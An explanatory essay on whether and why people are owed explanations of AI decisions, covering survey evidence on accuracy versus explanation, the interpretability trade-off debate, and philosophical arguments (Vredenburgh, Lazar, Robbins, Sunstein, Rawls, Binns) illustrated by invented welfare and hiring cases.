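An explanation moved choices about as much as a nine-point cut in wrongful rejections, if every percentage point counts equally. Wang and colleagues warn against using such figures as an exchange rate, because they average over people with different preferences. The researchers also left "meaningful" undefined and presented the explanation as free. Even so, accuracy outweighed explanation in this survey, which included quite inaccurate systems. That would be expected if accuracy had counted for less in the Danish survey because its systems differed little in performance.

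Applicants also did not value an explanation more when wrongful rejections became more common. If they wanted explanations only to catch mistakes, they should have wanted them more from a system that made three times as many. They may instead regard an explanation as a sign of respect, or doubt that it would help them overturn a bad decision. In either case, company X could not assume Nora would stop wanting an explanation once its system improved.

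### Does explanation cost accuracy?

The juries, the slider studies and the 2025 experiment all made people trade accuracy against explanation. Van der Veer and colleagues say they assumed this trade-off, and that the organisers chose accuracy levels to offer clear choices rather than to match real systems. The assumption goes back to at least 2016, when DARPA announced its explainable AI programme and described an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability.

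In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz say they know of no proof that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They contrast it with a conflict between two statistical measures of fairness, for which there is a formal impossibility theorem. A similar theorem about explanation would be hard to state, because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no precise definition.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and calls the trade-off a myth for much of the data used in important decisions. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict reoffending. Rudin found that a few rules based on age and the number of past crimes were just as accurate. Her claim is about structured data, such as tables with meaningful columns like income or previous convictions.

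Recent tests on such data mostly show little or no loss of accuracy from using interpretable models. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the best opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and an interpretable one 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so the opaque model would rank about 17 more pairs correctly in every thousand. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that outperformed other interpretable models on nearly every dataset and matched opaque ones on two. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks that found a limited loss of accuracy, and another of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off.

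Part of what people give up for an explanation may be training time rather than accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables of real data and finds that the methods designed to produce the sparsest models take significantly longer to train. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still calls the existence of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "contentious". But a bank that says it cannot explain its loan decisions without losing accuracy should at least have to show how much it would lose. Rudin proposes a stricter rule for high-stakes decisions, allowing an opaque model only when no interpretable model performs as well.

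The trade-off is more plausible for images and other unstructured data. Grote and Buchholz accept that opaque models usually perform best on medical images, at least in training conditions. They also describe a compromise: a neural network that compares parts of a breast scan with typical examples it has learned and shows which areas it used. It is nearly as accurate as the best opaque models. They think accuracy should clearly take priority in other cases, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Since scientists are far from understanding how proteins fold, and can test AlphaFold's predictions in the laboratory, it would make little sense to use a less accurate model because it is easier to interpret.

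People seem most attached to explanations in lending, hiring and criminal justice, where the data are often tables and an explanation requires little loss of accuracy. They give up explanations most readily in medical diagnosis, which often depends on images. This coincidence is convenient but imperfect. Kidney matching relies largely on structured data such as blood and tissue types, so the jurors may have given up an explanation that they could have had with almost no loss of accuracy. Hiring data are also more complex than a simple table when an employer has a language model read CVs.

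A company can also keep its opaque model and use a method such as SHAP or LIME to explain the outputs. This doesn't affect the model's accuracy, but the explanation may misdescribe how the model works. Many companies would find this the easiest option, yet none of these studies told participants that an explanation might be wrong. The jurors who chose system B for recruitment might have voted differently if they had known that its list of important facts was an approximation.

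Even a correct explanation may not satisfy people if the reasoning is strange to them. In a survey reported in *Position* (2026), 86.6% of participants could imagine a situation in which they would prefer an AI that reasons as people do to equally accurate alternatives, including one that accurately explained its unfamiliar reasoning. It was easy to say yes, since one such situation was enough. But over a quarter of participants also rated it essential that an AI decide much as they would with enough time and information.

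### Is a preference for interpretable medicine a "lethal prejudice"?

The philosopher Alex John London defends putting accuracy before explanation in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor can say why. A less accurate model puts their health at risk, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of some benefit that offsets the risk.

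Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a more accurate system does not necessarily make patients healthier. A diagnosis helps only if a doctor acts on it, and people often reject advice from an algorithm, especially after seeing it make a mistake or when they can't see how it works. Some doctors also don't need maximum accuracy. A pathologist may want a system only to point out suspicious areas of an image, and would then rather understand why it chose those areas than have the most accurate system.

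A less accurate system could do more good if doctors followed its advice more often. Suppose an opaque system is right in 95% of cases, an interpretable one in 90%, and doctors on their own in 80%. If doctors follow the opaque system half the time and otherwise use their own judgement, they will be right in 87.5% of cases. If they follow the interpretable one nine times out of ten, they will be right in 89%. This assumes that doctors are equally likely to follow correct and incorrect advice. Interpretability would help more if it let them recognise the system's mistakes.

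But the argument depends on how doctors behave, which can change. If training persuaded the doctors to follow the opaque system 70% of the time, they would be right in 90.5% of cases, and it would be the better choice again. Some evidence also suggests that interpretability helps less than expected. Grote and Buchholz describe an experiment in which people could follow a simple model's predictions more easily but made no better decisions with it and could not correct its mistakes. In another, interpretable models made people overconfident. Grote and Buchholz caution that the participants in such studies are typically not experts and have little at stake, so doctors might respond differently.

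London disagrees with Hatherley and colleagues less than the phrase "lethal prejudice" implies. London would accept a simpler model given good evidence that its benefits outweigh the lost accuracy, and Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems could bring patients substantial benefits. The two sides disagree mainly about who has to produce the evidence. A hospital could settle whether the simpler or the opaque version of a particular system is better by comparing the health of patients whose doctors used each one.

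The juries' medical votes support London's claim about what patients want, as Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge. But the jurors who expected system C to save lives assumed that its accuracy would carry over into treatment. One Coventry juror doubted this for a different reason, fearing that doctors working with a machine that is almost always right would stop trusting themselves and sometimes follow it when it was wrong, especially if it gave no explanation.

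## Do philosophers agree on why an explanation is owed?

Surveys and juries can show what people want from an AI system, but not what they are owed, since a person may be owed an explanation she never asks for or want one that nobody has a duty to give. Philosophers have defended the duty to explain in four main ways. Some value explanations as a means to other goods, such as correcting errors. Others argue that people need explanations to plan and to speak up for themselves. A third argument is that anyone with power over others must be able to explain how they use it. A fourth view is that explaining a decision to someone is a way of respecting her, whatever use she makes of the explanation.

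An invented case makes the four easier to compare. Marta picks fruit, earning $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights a year and nothing in the other 13. In a fortnight without work, she claims a benefit open to anyone who earned less than $800 that fortnight, and the welfare agency's AI system refuses her. Nobody can read the model directly, but in 95 cases out of 100 it behaves as if it followed a simple rule: divide the claimant's yearly income by 26 and refuse if the result is above $800. Marta's $26,000 a year averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the system refuses her even though she earned nothing in the fortnight of her claim.

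The Australian government made much the same mistake with its Robodebt scheme, which sent people automated notices to repay benefits, assuming they had earned their income evenly through the year. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* lists other welfare systems that fell short on standards such as transparency and due process, including fraud detection systems in Amsterdam and the UK, and a system in the Indian state of Telangana that denied food subsidies to poor residents.

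### Explanation as a means to other goods

The simplest argument starts from duties that hardly anyone disputes. The agency should correct its mistakes, avoid discrimination and make sure its staff trust the system only as far as it deserves. An explanation helps with these tasks, so the agency should provide one wherever it helps more than the alternatives would. This is an instrumental ground, because the explanation's value lies entirely in its effects.

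On this view, an explanation must contain whatever the person using it needs for the task. A caseworker who learns about the averaging rule can see that it doesn't suit seasonal work and can ask for Marta's payslips. Marta may not need to know about the rule, provided somebody corrects the mistake.

But an explanation is no longer owed when something else works better. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes Maya Krishnan's argument that people can detect and correct bias by looking at how a system's outcomes are distributed, without explaining the model. For example, the agency could find the fault by comparing refusal rates for seasonal and permanent workers. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) also recommends evaluating outcomes. People want explanations so that they can judge fairness, protect their autonomy and foresee social harm, and Taylor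 argues that explanations good enough for these purposes are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems.

Buijsman replies that even someone who cares only about outcomes has reason to want explanations. Like Hatherley and colleagues on medicine, he points out that a system's accuracy does little good if people use its advice badly. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they mostly stuck to their own answers when the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and put in less effort.

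These results don't show that explanations would have helped, and Buijsman concedes that current explanations typically fall short of this goal. He therefore recommends giving AI a smaller role, so that people can explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. At Marta's agency, the system might flag missing documents while a caseworker applies the income rule.

### Planning and speaking up for oneself

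Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) offers the best-known argument for an individual right. It relies on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view of rights as limits on what decision-makers may do, which people need in order to protect an important interest. In outline:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when an institution has power over them and they can't reasonably avoid it.
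2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations from such institutions.

Informed self-advocacy is a group of abilities that people use to get an institution to consider their interests when it makes its rules, to plan their lives around those rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. For instance, Marta can't decide whether to take extra work in the summer unless she knows how the agency will count her earnings in the winter.

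Critics are most likely to attack the third premise, since evidence of unfairness may be easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom several employers rejected after personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer, so they would need to be told why the employers thought the test was relevant before they could tell that there was something to challenge.

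Vredenburgh would require both a normative explanation, which states the relevant rules and the main reasons for them, and a causal explanation, which tells people what they generally have to do to get the outcome they want. The causal explanation describes real-world causes, such as what tends to make people able to repay loans. The counterfactual explanations that European judges have suggested instead identify which input would have changed one person's score.

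People should also have free access to an expert who can help them use the information. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, claimants received notices saying "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. Marta's agency would have to tell her that it averages income, why it thinks this is appropriate and what claimants with irregular earnings can do. It would also have to give her someone to call.

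Vredenburgh limits the burden of providing explanations by accepting high-level rules that are only approximately true of a complex process. The standard is looser for benefits that people compete for than for harms and entitlements, where the right rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply. A single employer's decision also matters less than a decision about credit, so Nora might have a claim to an explanation only if there were evidence of unfairness. Marta's claim would be much stronger because the law entitles her to the benefit.

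Cordasco and Véliz, in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. An explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is true and people can check it. They argue that in open-ended decisions, where the criteria have to be discovered along the way, these requirements conflict with accuracy, so requiring full explanations would make decisions worse. They think that where institutions do owe such explanations, the reason is legality, fairness or trust. Their objection has some force for hiring, since nobody can list in advance everything that makes a good employee, but little in Marta's case, because the benefit's income limit is a fixed rule.

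### Power over other people

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts with the people who run the system rather than with Marta. They use it to govern, meaning that they settle, implement and enforce the rules by which an institution works. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Power over others is in tension with individual liberty, with people's standing as equals and with a community's control over its own affairs.
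2. To relieve this tension, those who govern must follow proper procedures and have the right to govern, as well as pursue good ends.
3. They meet these standards only if reasonably competent citizens are able to find out that they do.
4. Citizens can't find this out unless those who govern can explain how they make decisions and who makes them.
5. Those who govern therefore owe explanations, chiefly to the political community.

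Lazar defends the third premise with an example. A town appoints 100 special constables by a secret random process and keeps no record of whom it chose. One of them orders you to pick up some rubbish that you didn't drop. Lazar argues that because none of the constables can prove their authority, the town has failed to give them any.

Some political philosophers reject this premise and think a government can be legitimate even if ordinary citizens can't tell that it is. The example supports Lazar where officials claim a right to be obeyed, but it gives less support to his further claim that people who can't tell whether others treat them as equals are not being treated as equals. A secretive employer might treat everyone equally, although its staff would have good reason to doubt it.

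The required content is more extensive than Vredenburgh's. The agency would have to be able to show:

- precisely which rules it applied, and whether it changed them to suit the software
- what data the model learned from, so that citizens can judge whether the data are appropriate evidence
- whether it treated similar claimants alike, and whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed the result
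- whether the system responded to facts that really matter for the decision
- which people made the decisions behind the system, and who authorised them to do so.

None of this requires a technical account of the model's inner workings. The agency doesn't have to send an explanation with every refusal, as long as it can give one when asked. Where openness would help people cheat, it can explain the system to elected representatives in private. Marta would still be able to see the reasons and evidence and mount a defence, because Lazar considers this part of proper procedure for anyone facing an adverse decision.

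Robodebt shows why Lazar asks about authority. A class action revealed that the system was averaging incomes, which he says it had no right to do. An explanation that only helped people correct their own debts would have left the government free to keep averaging everyone else's income.

Lazar also answers people who would put accuracy first, as most of the British jurors did in medicine. He grants that a patient may reasonably prefer a mysterious treatment that works better. But researchers can test treatments in trials, patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to get well. Governments and companies that use AI to control people often can't point to similar tests, reasons for trust or shared goals. Marta's agency, for example, saves money by refusing her.

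### Respect for persons

People can think about what happens to them and respond to reasons. Someone who makes an important decision about a person and tells her nothing treats her as if she lacked that ability. So the decision-maker owes her an explanation even if it changes nothing.

Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues defend a version of this argument in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, where they compare AI explanations with informed consent in medicine. Doctors in the United States once decided what was best for patients and often didn't tell them about the risks. Court cases and patients' movements changed this during the twentieth century. Menon and colleagues conclude that explaining is itself a way of recognising people as autonomous agents, even when they have few options. A patient who can only choose between one treatment and none still has a claim to know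 what the treatment involves.

Behrends, Basl and Grant argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that the wrong lies in the decision-maker's thinking. In their view, decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, covering both what they believe about a person and how they act towards her, and opaque systems sometimes lead them to violate these duties. An official who refuses Marta just because the system recommended it has arguably not considered her case at all, and a well-written letter explaining the refusal afterwards wouldn't change that.

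Respect may require telling people fewer facts than Lazar thinks. Doctors choose what to tell a patient according to what she needs and can absorb, and Menon and colleagues recommend the same for AI. For Marta, this would mean an honest account in plain words and a chance to ask questions. A form written mainly to protect the agency from lawsuits would not meet this standard, just as a patient's signature on pages she hasn't read is poor evidence that she was informed.

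Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, also appeal to informed consent. They base their argument on trust and deny that consent ends when a customer agrees to hand over her data. This argument suits businesses better than welfare agencies. Marta never consented in any useful sense, because she had no other agency to go to.

Another question is who can show respect. Taylor points out that to ask for someone's reasons is to treat them as a rational being, and compares asking an AI system for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) say in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that methods such as SHAP and LIME can't justify the weight a model gives to each fact, and that a justification has to come from the people who chose the data and trained the model. Although the agency's software has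 no reasons, its managers can give Marta their reasons for using averages.

### What would each argument require for Marta?

All four arguments support telling someone that the system averaged Marta's income. They differ on who should be told and what else the agency has to add.

| Reason for explaining | Who should receive the explanation | What it should contain | Is the 95% rule good enough? |
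|---|---|---|---|
| It serves other goods | Whoever can correct the mistake | Enough to find the mistake | Yes, if it leads to the correction |
| People need it to plan and object | Marta, with an expert's help | The rule, the reasons for it and what claimants can do | Only if Marta can plan around it and challenge it |
| Legitimate power requires it | Citizens or their representatives, and Marta if she challenges the refusal | The rules applied, the evidence, and who chose and authorised them | No |
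| It shows respect | Marta | An honest account that she can follow and question | Probably, if the agency says it is approximate |

The last column matters because most explanations of opaque systems are approximate. If the agency decides 100,000 claims a year, the simple rule gives a different answer from the model on 5,000 of them. Marta has no reason to care about those if the rule fits her own case and her payslips win the appeal. Citizens who want to know whether the agency is acting within the law do, because the model might be refusing some of those claims based on the claimant's address. Even when the rule and the model give the same answer, the model may have reached it another way, and Lazar wants to know precisely which rules the agency applied. But he says that legitimacy comes in degrees, so publishing the approximate rule would be better than publishing nothing.

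The arguments also lead to different conclusions when the system is right. Suppose Marta really did earn $1,000 in that fortnight, the refusal is correct and she is about to leave the country for good. An explanation wouldn't correct an error or help her plan future claims. If explanations are only a means to such ends, the agency could reasonably decide not to give her one, but if they express respect, it still owes her one. Lazar would ask whether the agency could explain its system to the public, and the answer wouldn't depend on Marta's plans.

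### The sceptics

Scott Robbins argued in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) that the duty to explain applies to decisions, because of the harm they can do, rather than to the systems that make them. So he saw no need to explain an AI system that does something harmless. The catch is that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. Robbins thought anyone who knows that could write those considerations into an ordinary program, without machine learning.

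The point about decisions is largely right, and Buijsman builds on it. But it doesn't follow that a justification alone would be enough. The agency might have an excellent justification for refusing someone who earned too much and still have reached that result by an unlawful rule. In reply to a similar suggestion, Lazar says that a justification shows whether a decision was permissible, but not how it was made or who had the authority to make it. The catch is also less serious than it seems, because people can recognise a bad consideration without having a complete list of good ones. A caseworker who couldn't list everything that indicates fraud would still know that a claimant's religion is not evidence of it.

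Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, is more sceptical about the methods. He argues that an explanation has no ethical value when people can check the output independently. A doctor who can take a biopsy doesn't need to know why a system classified a mole as cancerous. When people can't check the output, as when a system picks the "best" job candidate, they need to evaluate the considerations behind the choice. But a method such as SHAP translates patterns that humans can't put into words, so nobody can judge whether the translation is accurate. Robbins compares this to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members.

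Marta's case tests the first half of this argument well, because anyone with her payslips can check her income, but she still needs to know that income was the problem. Doctors know to order a biopsy, but a claimant refused without a reason may not know whether to send payslips, a lease or a birth certificate. The translation argument is stronger, but people can partly test a translation without knowing the language. Vredenburgh mentions checking whether a simplified model gives the same outputs as the opaque one on new cases. This would catch a bad approximation, though it couldn't prove that a good one describes how the opaque model works.

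Robbins's conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers only programs that explain individual outputs after the fact. He accepts that explanations are essential in some settings and recommends avoiding opaque models there. Lazar could agree with nearly all of this, since the records of rules, data and authority that he asks for don't come from SHAP.

In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues raised a different worry that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Human officials are also opaque, since they often don't know why they reached a decision and may make up their reasons afterwards. If a caseworker's explanation of her own decision is good enough, it seems unfair to demand more from software.

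Lazar answers that institutions can explain their decisions without reading anyone's mind. A caseworker can say what procedure she followed, what evidence she used and who authorised her to decide, and an agency can answer the same questions about its software, so the same standard applies to both. Vredenburgh thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because algorithms are easier to explain, and Taylor reports that Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue for holding automated systems to a higher standard of transparency. The best reason for a higher standard seems to be scale, because a badly chosen rule in a national system affects everyone who claims, far more people than one prejudiced caseworker could harm.

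In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) make the most general argument against this right. They argue that in most cases it is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what matters. Sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. They also object to holding automated decisions to a higher standard than comparable areas of public policy.

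It is hard to say how rare the cases are. An audit could have found Robodebt's averaging, which supports Karlan and Kugelberg's view. But audits and appeals often depend on explanations too. Vredenburgh notes that an appeals process doesn't help people who don't know whether they should appeal. An annual audit might eventually get the averaging rule changed, but that would be too late for Marta, who needs the money this fortnight.

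### Do they disagree about values?

Philosophers mostly disagree about the basis of the duty to explain, not about which values count. Lazar calls Vredenburgh's argument excellent and complementary to his own, and says power is not the only reason explanations matter. Cordasco and Véliz reject self-advocacy as a sufficient basis but still think some institutions owe explanations. The sceptics share many of the same values. Robbins judges explanation methods by whether they promote autonomy, control, safety and trust, and finds that they don't. Taylor recommends checking outcomes to pursue the goods that people hoped explanations would bring.

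The one real disagreement about values is over whether only outcomes matter, or whether people's relationship to those who make decisions about them also matters in itself. If an agency's secret system never made a mistake and never discriminated, someone who cares only about good outcomes would see nothing wrong with it. Lazar would object because citizens could not see or control how the agency governed them, which is also why he would want to overthrow a wise and kind dictator. A defender of respect would object that the agency never treats claimants as people who can understand reasons. No agency runs a system like that, so in practice there are usually errors to catch as well.

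The disagreement still matters in practice, because the reason an explanation is owed determines what can replace or outweigh it. If explanations matter only for catching errors, Marta's agency could stop writing to claimants once it had a good enough audit, and spend the savings on benefits. If claimants need explanations in order to plan, or if respect requires them, the audit could not replace the letters. And if the agency owes the public an account of its power, it would have to publish the averaging rule and say who approved it, even after paying Marta.

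## Can people accept the same explanation for different reasons?

The philosophers who disagree about why Marta deserves an explanation could all support sending her the same letter. In it, the welfare agency would tell her that it refused her claim because it averaged her yearly income, and that she could send payslips to show what she earned that fortnight. If people often agree like this, designers may not need a consensus on values.

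Political philosophers and lawyers have studied the general version of this problem: how people with different moral views can live under the same rules. John Rawls looked for agreement on principles, while the legal scholar Cass Sunstein looks for it in particular cases. Defenders of public reason ask which reasons people could accept, whether or not they do.

### Conflicts that no ranking settles

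Value pluralism helps to explain why people who share the same values keep disagreeing. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin and the moral philosopher Bernard Williams defend it in *Pluralism and Liberalism* (1994), a short reply to a critic, George Crowder. They deny that all values can be compared on a common scale, such as the one utilitarians promise. They also deny that any general rule, such as one that always puts justice before loyalty, can settle every conflict.

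Suppose the file of Aron, the successful candidate, contains the dates of his past jobs and a letter about his treatment for depression. If Nora wants to check whether the company compared them fairly, the dates would help her a lot and the letter hardly at all. If fairness always took priority over privacy, she would get both, and if privacy always took priority, she would get neither. Most people would probably let her see the dates but not the letter. A utilitarian could reach the same answer by estimating how much each disclosure would help or hurt, so the example counts against priority rules but not against measuring both values on a common scale.

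Crowder thought pluralists had to admit that reason can't determine such choices. Berlin and Williams reply that he seems to confuse two claims. Reason doesn't require one value to win every conflict, but people can still say reasonable things about a particular one. They can discuss whether Nora should see the dates, and may come to agree. If they can't, a general rule is unlikely to help, because they are at least as likely to disagree about the rule.

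Pluralism is different from relativism, which *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines as the view that no moral system is more correct than another. If a company thinks applicants deserve no privacy at all, a pluralist can say it is wrong, because privacy is a real value even when something else outweighs it. A relativist would consider the company no more mistaken than its critics.

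Pluralism also differs from uncertainty. If we don't know whether a hiring system is accurate, we can find out by testing it. But someone who knows every fact about Aron's file, and is certain that his privacy should take priority, can still think that Nora has lost something she had a good claim to.

Some of Berlin's readers think he usually took the bleaker view that reason can't resolve these conflicts, and they regard the 1994 reply as an exception. Even on the more hopeful view, no designer can program one ranking of fairness and privacy and expect it to be right every time. But Berlin and Williams accept that simple, published rules are better than individual judgement for some matters of public policy. Marta's agency decides 100,000 claims a year, which is too many to debate individually.

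### The same principles for different reasons

Rawls expected reasonable people to go on disagreeing about how to live, so he looked for principles they could support from within their own moral or religious outlooks. He called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. In an example from Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), Catholics might accept a conception of justice because of their natural law tradition, while secular humanists accept much the same conception for other reasons. Unlike parties to a truce, each side thinks the principles are right and would keep to them even if it became strong enough to impose its own.

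Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. He argues that choosing values for AI is a political problem rather than a metaphysical one. Designers need principles that people with different beliefs consider fair, but they don't have to discover the true moral theory.

Human rights are one source of such principles. Some people support them because they consider human life sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have tended to reduce harm. Gabriel notes that philosophers have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the most widely supported rights mostly forbid people to harm each other. Rights to goods and services would give designers more guidance but have less support.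 A right to an explanation seems closer to these, since somebody has to produce the explanation.

Gabriel also considers published AI principles such as transparency, which PwC supports in order to build trust and Tencent supports by appealing to people's right to know. An overlapping consensus can easily accommodate these different reasons, but the two companies also mean different things by transparency, so they don't support the same principle. Gabriel adds that companies issued the largest share of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, so overlap between the documents may not reflect overlap between the people AI affects. He concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that a consensus has real value only if it results from deep and inclusive discussion, since nobody knows the whole truth and an open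 discussion can bring up considerations that the drafters missed.

An explanation designed on this model would appeal only to principles that people share. Company X could tell Nora that it is giving her its reasons so that she can check them and object. A socialist, a libertarian and a Catholic could all endorse that purpose. The company could not defend rejecting her by saying that markets reward the deserving, because many applicants don't believe that.

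Principles everyone can support may be too general to settle a conflict. Nora and Aron both accept fairness and privacy, so the company can't decide what to do with Aron's file just by looking at the values they share.

Gabriel suggests that designers could combine the search for an overlap with other methods. One is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who didn't know whether she would be Nora or Aron would want rejected applicants to be able to check a comparison, but wouldn't want a stranger to read about her depression. She might choose to release the job dates without the name.

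This works less well when the same fact is both private and decisive. If Aron got the job because of how he had coped with his depression, no partial disclosure could both protect him and let Nora check the decision. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would probably choose safety and, more tentatively, opportunities for human control and limits on inequality, but he does not list explanation. He also considers voting, which would settle what to do with Aron's file but would not convince those who lost the vote.

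### Agreeing about the case

People who cannot agree on a theory of justice often agree on who should win a case. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. People accept an outcome and a modest reason for it, and leave the deeper justification open. For example, people can vote for the same law protecting an endangered species, some because they think humans have duties to nature, some because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and some because it might yield a medicine.

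His main example is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write criminal sentencing guidelines. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had enough evidence to say how small differences in punishment affect crime. The Commission gave up on both theories and started from the average sentences that judges had given in the past, departing from them where it could give a specific reason.

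People can also agree on an abstract phrase but disagree about how to apply it. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers such agreements crucial for writing constitutions. Legislators do something similar when they create a regulator, agree that its rules must be "feasible" or "reasonable", and leave others to decide what those words mean. The OECD's request for explanations "where feasible and useful" is an agreement of this sort, which is probably one reason so many governments could sign up to it.

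Sunstein is more interested in agreement on cases, partly because judges have many cases to decide and little time. Such agreement is also easier on the losers, who "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has declared their deepest convictions mistaken. A manager who believes that employers should be free to hire whomever they like could lose an argument about Nora's letter without having to give up that belief.

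Marta's letter fits this model well, because it gives a result and a specific reason without mentioning autonomy, legitimacy or respect. Example-based explanations also resemble the analogies that lawyers use, but they can leave out the principle that makes a similarity or difference relevant. Lawyers have to name that principle because any two cases differ in some way. If company X shows Nora Aron's CV and tells her only that his was similar but better, she can't tell what made it better. The company would have to add that it prefers people who stay longer in their jobs.

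Even then, people may disagree about which similarities matter. Sunstein discusses a man who traded a gun for cocaine. The US Supreme Court had to decide whether he had "used" a firearm in a drug sale, which carried a minimum sentence of thirty years. The majority thought trading a gun was dangerous in much the same way as using one as a weapon, because it put the gun into criminals' hands. Justice Antonin Scalia thought it was decisive that the man had threatened nobody.

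Some critics object that reasoning from past cases ties people to existing practice, a complaint Sunstein traces to Jeremy Bentham. The objection is serious when AI systems learn from past decisions. Everyone at company X might agree that career gaps should count against applicants simply because its recruiters have always treated them that way. Sunstein admits that the Sentencing Commission may have copied ignorance or prejudice along with past sentences.

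Sunstein replies that analogies can also spread reform. After the Supreme Court ruled against racially segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*, courts reasoned by analogy from the ruling to strike down segregation elsewhere, and later sex discrimination. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, likewise argues that incompletely theorised agreements can produce progress over time. Sunstein also treats his view as a presumption, and accepts that judges sometimes need a theory to decide a case well.

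Whether the reply works for AI explanations depends on who hears about them. If the agency pays Marta after seeing her payslips, everyone can agree with that result without discussing whether averaging is lawful, and the agency can go on averaging other people's incomes. Another seasonal worker could argue that his case is like hers, but only if he knows that she won and why. Courts publish many decisions and the reasons for them, whereas agencies and employers usually write only to the person concerned. Agreement on individual explanations is therefore likely to favour existing practice unless somebody publishes them, without names, for others to cite.

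### Reasons that people could accept

The computer scientist Reuben Binns considers whose standards should determine whether an organisation has explained itself adequately. Suppose a bank tells an applicant it has refused how its credit model works and why it considers the model appropriate. She may still think it unfair to judge her by how other people have behaved, or doubt that a correlation is a good enough reason to refuse her. If the bank's standards apply, explaining the decision becomes a formality, but if hers do, anyone with unusual views could reject even the most responsible use of an algorithm.

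Binns proposes settling such disputes through public reason, the principle that people who exercise power over others must justify it in terms that all reasonable people could accept. In an example he borrows from the philosopher David Estlund, it would be wrong to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine even if the Pope had a direct line to God. A bank should likewise be able to defend its refusals without relying on beliefs that its customers could reasonably reject.

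This makes justification part of the explanation. The bank might describe where its data came from, how often the model makes each kind of mistake, why the cut-off is reasonable and what it did to prevent discrimination. If it could say only that a neural network produced the result, its justification might fail by default. Public reason also limits which complaints are valid. If a landlord's old system favoured members of one religion and the new one doesn't, those who lose the advantage have no valid objection, because their religion isn't a reason everyone could accept for giving them better access to housing.

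The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues from public reason that organisations should have a legal duty to show they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. *Explainability, public reason, and medical artificial intelligence* argues instead that public reason requires a reason for permitting an AI system, but that this reason need not include how the system reaches its outputs. If a regulator has rigorously tested a diagnostic tool, patients could accept that as a reason to use it even if nobody can explain how it works. This seems right where doctors can check results against patients' health. It is less convincing for hiring, where an applicant may reject the company's idea of a successful employee and so have no reason to care how well the system predicts who will fit it.

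*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* questions whether the reasons have to come from the decision-maker, since outsiders can sometimes find them in social norms and practices. Outside researchers did discover why the hospital algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs, but Nora can't count on a research team taking an interest in company X.

The answer depends largely on who counts as reasonable. Some applicants object to any decision based on statistics about other people, however accurate, and want someone to consider them as individuals. If company X calls them unreasonable, it can ignore its strongest critics and still claim that every reasonable person could accept its reasons. Binns doesn't specify the shared principles. He expects them to emerge from deliberation between equal citizens, and admits that philosophers disagree about how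 this should work.

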